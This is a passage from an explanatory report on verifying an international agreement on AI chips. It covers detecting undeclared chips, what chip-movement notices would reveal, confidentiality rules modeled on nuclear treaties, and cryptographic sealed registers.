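The main risk is that an operator keeps a good chip and returns a worthless one under its number. If the returned chip still runs, the repairer can catch the substitution by having it sign a random number. A dead chip cannot do this, so the repairer would have to rely on the label and physical inspection. Governments could also compare data centers and visit those that return unusually many chips, or an unusually high share that cannot be tested.

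They would need to know the normal replacement rate to make that comparison. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 GPUs a year, or about five chips. That is less than half the lowest rate assumed in the earlier estimate of notices. A site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year at 0.45 percent and 4,000 a year at 4 percent. Until large operators publish their own figures, inspectors would have trouble telling whether 2,000 replacements was suspicious.

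### Looking for chips that nobody declared

Every check described so far starts from an entry in the register. If an owner sends no notices about 20,000 hidden chips and reports its other chips truthfully, inspectors could check every entry, find no errors and still miss the hidden cluster. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied on inspecting facilities. The agency later began to assess what it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities as a whole.

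New START had the same gap, but hidden missiles would have been easier to find than hidden AI chips. Launchers were few and large, and many were silos that satellites had photographed for decades. A hidden chip could be running in any of the world's tens of thousands of data centers.

The most promising check is for governments to compare the chips that leave chip plants with those in the register. They could do this because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Suppose a country's plants ship a million chips in a year. Its register lists 940,000 of them, and its records show 25,000 exported and 20,000 destroyed. That leaves 15,000 unexplained. The comparison works only if the checking government can trust the production figure, which would probably require monitors at the plants. It would also miss chips made before the monitoring began.

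For those older chips, investigators would have to reconstruct sales. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes how C4ADS, an American nonprofit, did this for chips reaching China. C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million in recent purchases by Chinese research institutions, and $13.4 million of GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Purchases through shell companies made up the largest category. Some import records listed suspiciously round values or no weight. Such records can expose a smuggling route, but they cannot establish how many chips are missing, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

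Electricity use could help find large sites. At 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, 50,000 H100s would draw about 62 megawatts before cooling, while 5,000 would draw about six, which would be hard to distinguish from the use of ordinary data centers and factories. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may work if governments only care about sites with more than 50,000 chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes such remote methods among ten ways of detecting unauthorized training or data centers, because they need little or no access to the suspected country.

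Hidden chips sometimes leave accidental traces. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, which need a US license for export to China, through unprotected monitoring pages with Chinese internet addresses. Lava cautioned that such an address "is not definitive" because the hardware could be elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. In November another group matched patterns in the published weights of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, to training on Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that the weights could not show where those chips were, and that the developers may have rented them abroad.

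Leads like these are useful only if someone can follow them up. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would combine them with intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to undeclared sites. A government that refused such visits could still offer monitoring at its chip plants, which would at least stop the hidden stock from growing. Chips hidden before monitoring began would become less of a threat each year as they wore out.

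## What the notices would reveal, and how disclosure could be limited

Notices detailed enough to check would also tell the receiving government a lot about its rival's AI industry. A single notice that a server moved between two buildings reveals little, but a few weeks of notices about the same chips can expose a company's plans.

### Five weeks at one data center

In this invented example, an American company stores 18,000 H100s in warehouse A and 12,000 in warehouse B. Over three weeks it sends 20,000 of them to one data center, and the Chinese government receives every notice. The last column counts chips that technicians remove for repair and replace with spares already at the site.

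| Week | Leave warehouse A | Leave warehouse B | Installed by end of week | Removed for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 8 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 17,000 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 72 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 64 |

Beijing could work out the cluster's maximum computing capacity from its size. By the arithmetic behind the MIRI draft, 20,000 H100s could finish a banned training run of 10^24 operations in about 14 hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many operations, which would take this cluster a little over two days.

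The repair figures suggest when heavy use began. In the first three weeks, technicians remove chips at an annual rate of about 4 percent, the middle estimate used earlier. At that rate, a full cluster of 20,000 chips would lose about 15 a week, but in week 4 it loses 72. Most likely, the operator has started running the whole cluster hard and weak chips are failing.

That reading could be wrong. If the repair contract calls for replacing whole boards of eight, 72 removals mean only nine failed chips, fewer than normal. Beijing could check for this in the register by seeing whether the removed chips came from the same servers in groups of eight. It would find it harder to rule out a bad production batch, a cooling fault or damage in transit.

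With almost no analysis, Beijing would also learn from the notices that the warehouses still hold 10,000 chips, which is how many the company could add without new deliveries. It could trace the identifiers through earlier notices to the packaging plant and the server maker, which links the supplier to its customer. If removals continued for a year at the rate of weeks 4 and 5, they would come to about 18 percent of the cluster, a figure that the supplier's competitors would like to have.

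The notices would not reveal what the chips were doing. A company could have spent the same five weeks training a new model, answering questions from users of an old one, or renting the cluster to a drug company. To confirm a declared use, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator supply enough information for a data center trusted by both sides to repeat part of the work and compare the results. This requires access to the operator's code, which they consider a major downside.

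### What the receiving government gains

If the first trucks leave on day 1 and notices are due within five days, Beijing learns of them by day 6. Technicians mount the last server on day 28, so Beijing has about three weeks to ask questions, request an inspection or begin its own build-up. But on day 6 it would know only about the first few thousand chips, and it might not recognize the pattern until the second week.

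Knowing the size of a rival's chip reserve is useful even when no chips are moving. If notices showed 30,000 chips in storage, a government could plan for that number. Without notices, a cautious government would have to guess, and would probably guess high.

Notices would also prevent some false alarms. Analysts who see a line of trucks outside a large data center might not know whether the operator is secretly expanding it or sending old servers away for destruction. They could find out from the notices within days, and years of notices would show them what normal traffic looks like, as American officials expected of the missile notices. The benefit is greatest for a government that would otherwise speed up its own program out of fear.

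### What the reporting side gives up

An attacker could use a chip register that includes coordinates as a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes the same problem in talks with North Korea, which does not want to hand over a list of nuclear sites that could help the United States plan a preventive attack. Chips are more exposed than silos, because an attacker can stop a whole cluster by destroying the data center's power transformers.

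The added danger varies by site. Satellites can already see the largest data centers, and companies announce many of them, so a notice gives an attacker little new information about their location. A notice about a warehouse could reveal more. The 30,000 chips in the example are worth roughly $940 million at the 2025 price mentioned earlier, about $31,000 per H100, and before the move they sit in two buildings that few outsiders would have reason to notice.

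The same facts could also cause commercial harm. At that price the 20,000 chips are worth about $625 million, so anyone who saw the notices early could trade on a large order before other investors knew. News of a rise in repairs could move the chip maker's share price. Cloud companies could learn how much capacity their competitors were holding back, and an AI developer could guess when a rival was about to start a large training run.

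These harms would fall mostly on companies, while the benefits would go to governments. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these harms because they think a race toward superintelligence is a greater risk. A government seeking only a modest agreement on stockpiles could not use that argument and would have to keep the harms smaller.

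### Industry's objections

Chip makers and cloud companies have not had to respond to a plan for status notices, but they have objected to related measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association has complained about tracking technology built into chips. That complaint is much weaker against written reports, because large operators already record where each server is.

A notice cannot switch off a chip, so worries about backdoors and kill switches do not apply to it directly. Those worries would apply if governments checked the notices with software that made chips report their own location.

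Confidentiality is the harder objection. Most data center operators in Malaysia have promised their clients not to disclose information about them, according to the analyst quoted earlier. A notice modeled on New START's would give only a chip's holder, place and status, so the operator would not have to name its clients. But Washington's newest rules are largely about who uses the chips, so a notice that left out the user would not satisfy Washington.

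### How the nuclear treaties kept notices secret

New START's notices went from one government to the other, and neither published them. The Protocol also barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission, even after leaving the job. The public received only totals, though each government was free to publish more about its own forces. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, complained that the first release contained just six numbers, three for each country, far less data than was published under START I.

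Even six published numbers let readers work out more than was disclosed, because anyone who knows all but one part of a total can calculate the missing part. The United States reported 882 deployed missiles and bombers. Kristensen already knew that 450 were ICBMs and 288 were SLBMs, so he concluded that the other 144 were bombers. He lacked a reliable breakdown for Russia, so he could not tell which missiles it had cut.

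Kristensen also thought that publishing so little could make it harder to bring other nuclear powers into arms control. Countries outside a chip agreement might likewise distrust two large powers that exchanged detailed records but published only a few totals.

In May 1994, START I's joint commission agreed on an annex with more elaborate rules. The annex, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications*, barred each side from publishing the original text of the other's notices and sorted the notices' contents into three groups.

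| Rule | Notices it covered, for example |
|---|---|
| No release | Accidental loss of a weapon, identifiers of mobile missiles, missile flight tests |
| Release allowed three months after the activity ended | Ordinary inventory changes, completed transits, conversions and eliminations |
| The same, unless the sender objected | Transfers to another country, movements of mobile launchers, large bomber exercises |

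Neither side could ever publish geographic coordinates or people's names from notices in any group. The annex did not restrict officials who needed the information to carry out the treaty.

The list of notices also includes an exception for crises. During an "operational dispersal", when a country spread out its mobile forces to protect them, it could suspend its notices and refuse inspections. Afterwards it had to send every notice it had withheld. Governments could copy this for chips, so that neither side had to report locations while it feared an attack. But a government planning a surge could falsely claim to fear an attack, and its notices would stop when the other side most needed them.

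### How much warning each remedy would cost

START I's annex restricted what the public learned, but the other government still received every notice promptly. Several of the worries about chip notices concern what the other government would learn, so a chip agreement might need to withhold information from it too. The table applies six versions of a notice rule to the example, in which the first chips leave on day 1 and the cluster is complete on day 28.

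| Rule | What it hides from Beijing | When Beijing could see the build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Full notices, kept from the public | Nothing | From day 6 |
| Full notices to a neutral body, which takes a week to review them | Everything below an agreed alarm level | From day 13 |
| Region instead of address | Which site receives the chips | From day 6, but not that they form one cluster |
| Notices 90 days late | Current plans | From day 91 |
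| Totals in bands, every three months | Most details | As late as day 91, or never |
| Sealed notices, opened at random | Nearly everything | Possibly never |

Sending notices only to the other government, as under New START, would protect companies from investors and competitors without reducing the warning that government receives, but it would not protect data centers from its missiles or spies. A neutral body could instead hold the notices and alert Beijing only when, say, a site gained more than 10,000 chips in a month. The alert would have to be automatic, because the MIRI draft gives Washington and Beijing a veto that the government responsible for a build-up could use to block it.

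New START already allowed coarse locations for bombers visiting foreign countries, but for most purposes its coordinates were precise to one minute of latitude and longitude, or about a mile. That is too exact to hide a data center, because anyone with a satellite picture could search a square mile. A notice naming only a region several hundred kilometers across would hide it better. But it would not show whether 20,000 chips were in one building or spread over 20 towns, and chips in one building could train a large model together far more easily. Inspectors would still need the exact address of any chip they chose to check.

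A delay protects information that loses value with time. Three months after a sale, the supplier's quarterly results may already reflect it, so releasing the notice publicly then would do little harm to markets. Delaying the notice to the other government would do far more harm. By day 91, the cluster in the example has been complete for 63 days, long enough for more than 100 training runs of the size that the MIRI draft bans.

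Each company could report its stored chips only as a band, such as 0 to 25,000 or 25,000 to 50,000. A drop from 30,000 to 10,000 would then appear in the next report, but an equally large drop from 24,000 to 4,000 would not. Bands are better suited to public totals than to warning of movements, because a band can hide a movement almost as large as its own width and a government that knows the boundaries can plan around them.

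### A sealed register

Cryptography lets the owner of information make a full declaration now and reveal it later, one piece at a time. The owner runs the text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text, and the smallest change to the text produces a different code. The owner hands over the code, which cryptographers call a commitment, and keeps the text. If the owner later reveals the text, the other side runs it through the same function and checks that the codes match.

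In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) proposed that governments reluctant to declare their arsenals could make a cryptographic commitment to the numbers, types and storage places of their warheads while keeping that information secret. Philippe, Glaser and Felten later developed the idea with North Korea's nuclear sites as the example.

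The key step is combining many entries into one code. The register below has four entries, each for one eight-chip server. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones, which commonly have 64 characters.

| Entry | Contents | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stored, warehouse A | 4c |
| 2 | Stored, warehouse B | 91 |
| 3 | Installed, data center C | e7 |
| 4 | In repair, workshop D | 2a |

The owner hashes the first pair of codes, 4c and 91, to get 58, and the second pair, e7 and 2a, to get b3. It then hashes 58 and b3 to get 0d. On 1 March it sends the other government only 0d, which commits the owner to all four entries.

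On 20 March the other government asks to see entry 3. The owner sends the text of that entry plus two codes, 2a and 58. The other government hashes the text to get e7, combines it with 2a to get b3, and combines 58 with b3 to get 0d. This matches the code it received on 1 March, so it knows the owner has not changed entry 3 since then. If the owner had changed "installed" to "stored", the final code would have been different. The other government learns nothing about where the other three servers are.

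Each entry also needs a long random number, which the owner reveals only when it opens that entry. Without the number, the other government could identify the entry by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. If a server could have one of seven statuses at any of 1,000 sites, there would be only 7,000 possibilities, which a computer could hash almost instantly.

The method works for very large registers because doubling the list adds only one code to each answer. The roughly 14.4 million American chips would fill 1.8 million eight-chip servers, and opening one entry in a register of those servers would take 21 codes, or less than a kilobyte.

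Philippe and colleagues add a test for hidden sites. They divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 squares, each about a mile across, and give every square an entry, even those with no site. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the square and North Korea would open that entry. A listed site could wait for a later inspection, but a square listed as empty would require a special one, so North Korea would risk exposure if it left a site out.

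The same test could help with undeclared chips if governments accepted such inspections. They would also need to limit the number of challenges, because a government that could open squares without limit would soon see the whole map.

A sealed register could also start before any agreement exists, since handing over one code reveals nothing. Beijing and Washington could each seal a list of their chips now and open parts of it years later. Neither could rewrite its list in the meantime to account for chips that had disappeared. The sealed entries could still be false, so inspectors would have to visit the servers.

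### Sealing each notice

A sealed inventory does not record movements made after its owner seals it. For warheads, Stimson Center (2021) describes sending a new code after each event, with each code linked to the one before. The other side can then ask to see a single item of data, such as a warhead's location on one date.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry 2025) adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. When American technicians begin and finish maintenance on a warhead in Texas, Russia receives two sealed updates, each with a proof that it follows the treaty's rules. Russia cannot tell which warhead either update concerns, or even that both concern the same one. Russia later asks to see the second update's type of work, location and link to the previous update. It learns that the work was maintenance in Texas,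 and it can deduce that the warhead was also there at the earlier update, because maintenance does not move a warhead.

Opening one entry reveals part of the entry next to it, and the same would happen with chips. If Washington opened a notice that a chip had reached a repairer, along with the link to the previous notice, Beijing would learn which data center had sent the chip.

Russia and the United States distrust each other's cryptographic standards, so Perry hashes each item with both an American and a Russian function. A government would have to defeat both to fake an entry. A system between the United States and China could pair an American function with a Chinese one.

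The number of notices is a bigger obstacle. Perry designed the system for several updates a day. Even with one entry per server, the middle estimate for the United States was six million entries a year, or about 16,000 a day. The timing of sealed notices can also reveal activity, since 2,500 from one company in a week would suggest a large move. Perry notes that an observer could use satellite pictures to guess which sealed updates belong together. If Washington instead sent one code a day for its whole register, an observer could not tell from the codes which days were busy.

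Sealed notices work well for catching lies but give little warning of a build-up. Moving the 2,500 servers in the example would produce about 7,500 notices, one for each server's departure, arrival and installation, among roughly 460,000 American notices in the same four weeks. If Beijing opened 100 of these at random, one or two would probably come from the build-up, and they would look like routine deliveries.

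Washington could restore some of the warning by proving, each time it sent a code, that no site had gained more than 10,000 chips in the past month. In the example, the data center passes that threshold during week 2, so Washington could no longer produce the proof and would have to explain why by day 19. Perry uses the same method in a case where a blizzard delays a train carrying warheads past the treaty's limit. Russia cannot prove that the journey followed the rules, so it flags an exception and gives its reason. But Perry's proofs only compare successive updates about a single warhead. Counting chips across a whole country would need a new kind of proof, and the two governments would have to agree on a threshold high enough to keep ordinary deliveries private.

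Researchers have begun to apply sealing to what the chips do, which movement notices cannot show. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable that carries data into or out of a data center. The devices would hash all the traffic, and an auditor could later ask the operator to send selected data to a secure facility that checks it without exposing it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Operators would have to keep the data long enough to answer an auditor's requests, and the system would miss traffic on any cable without a device.
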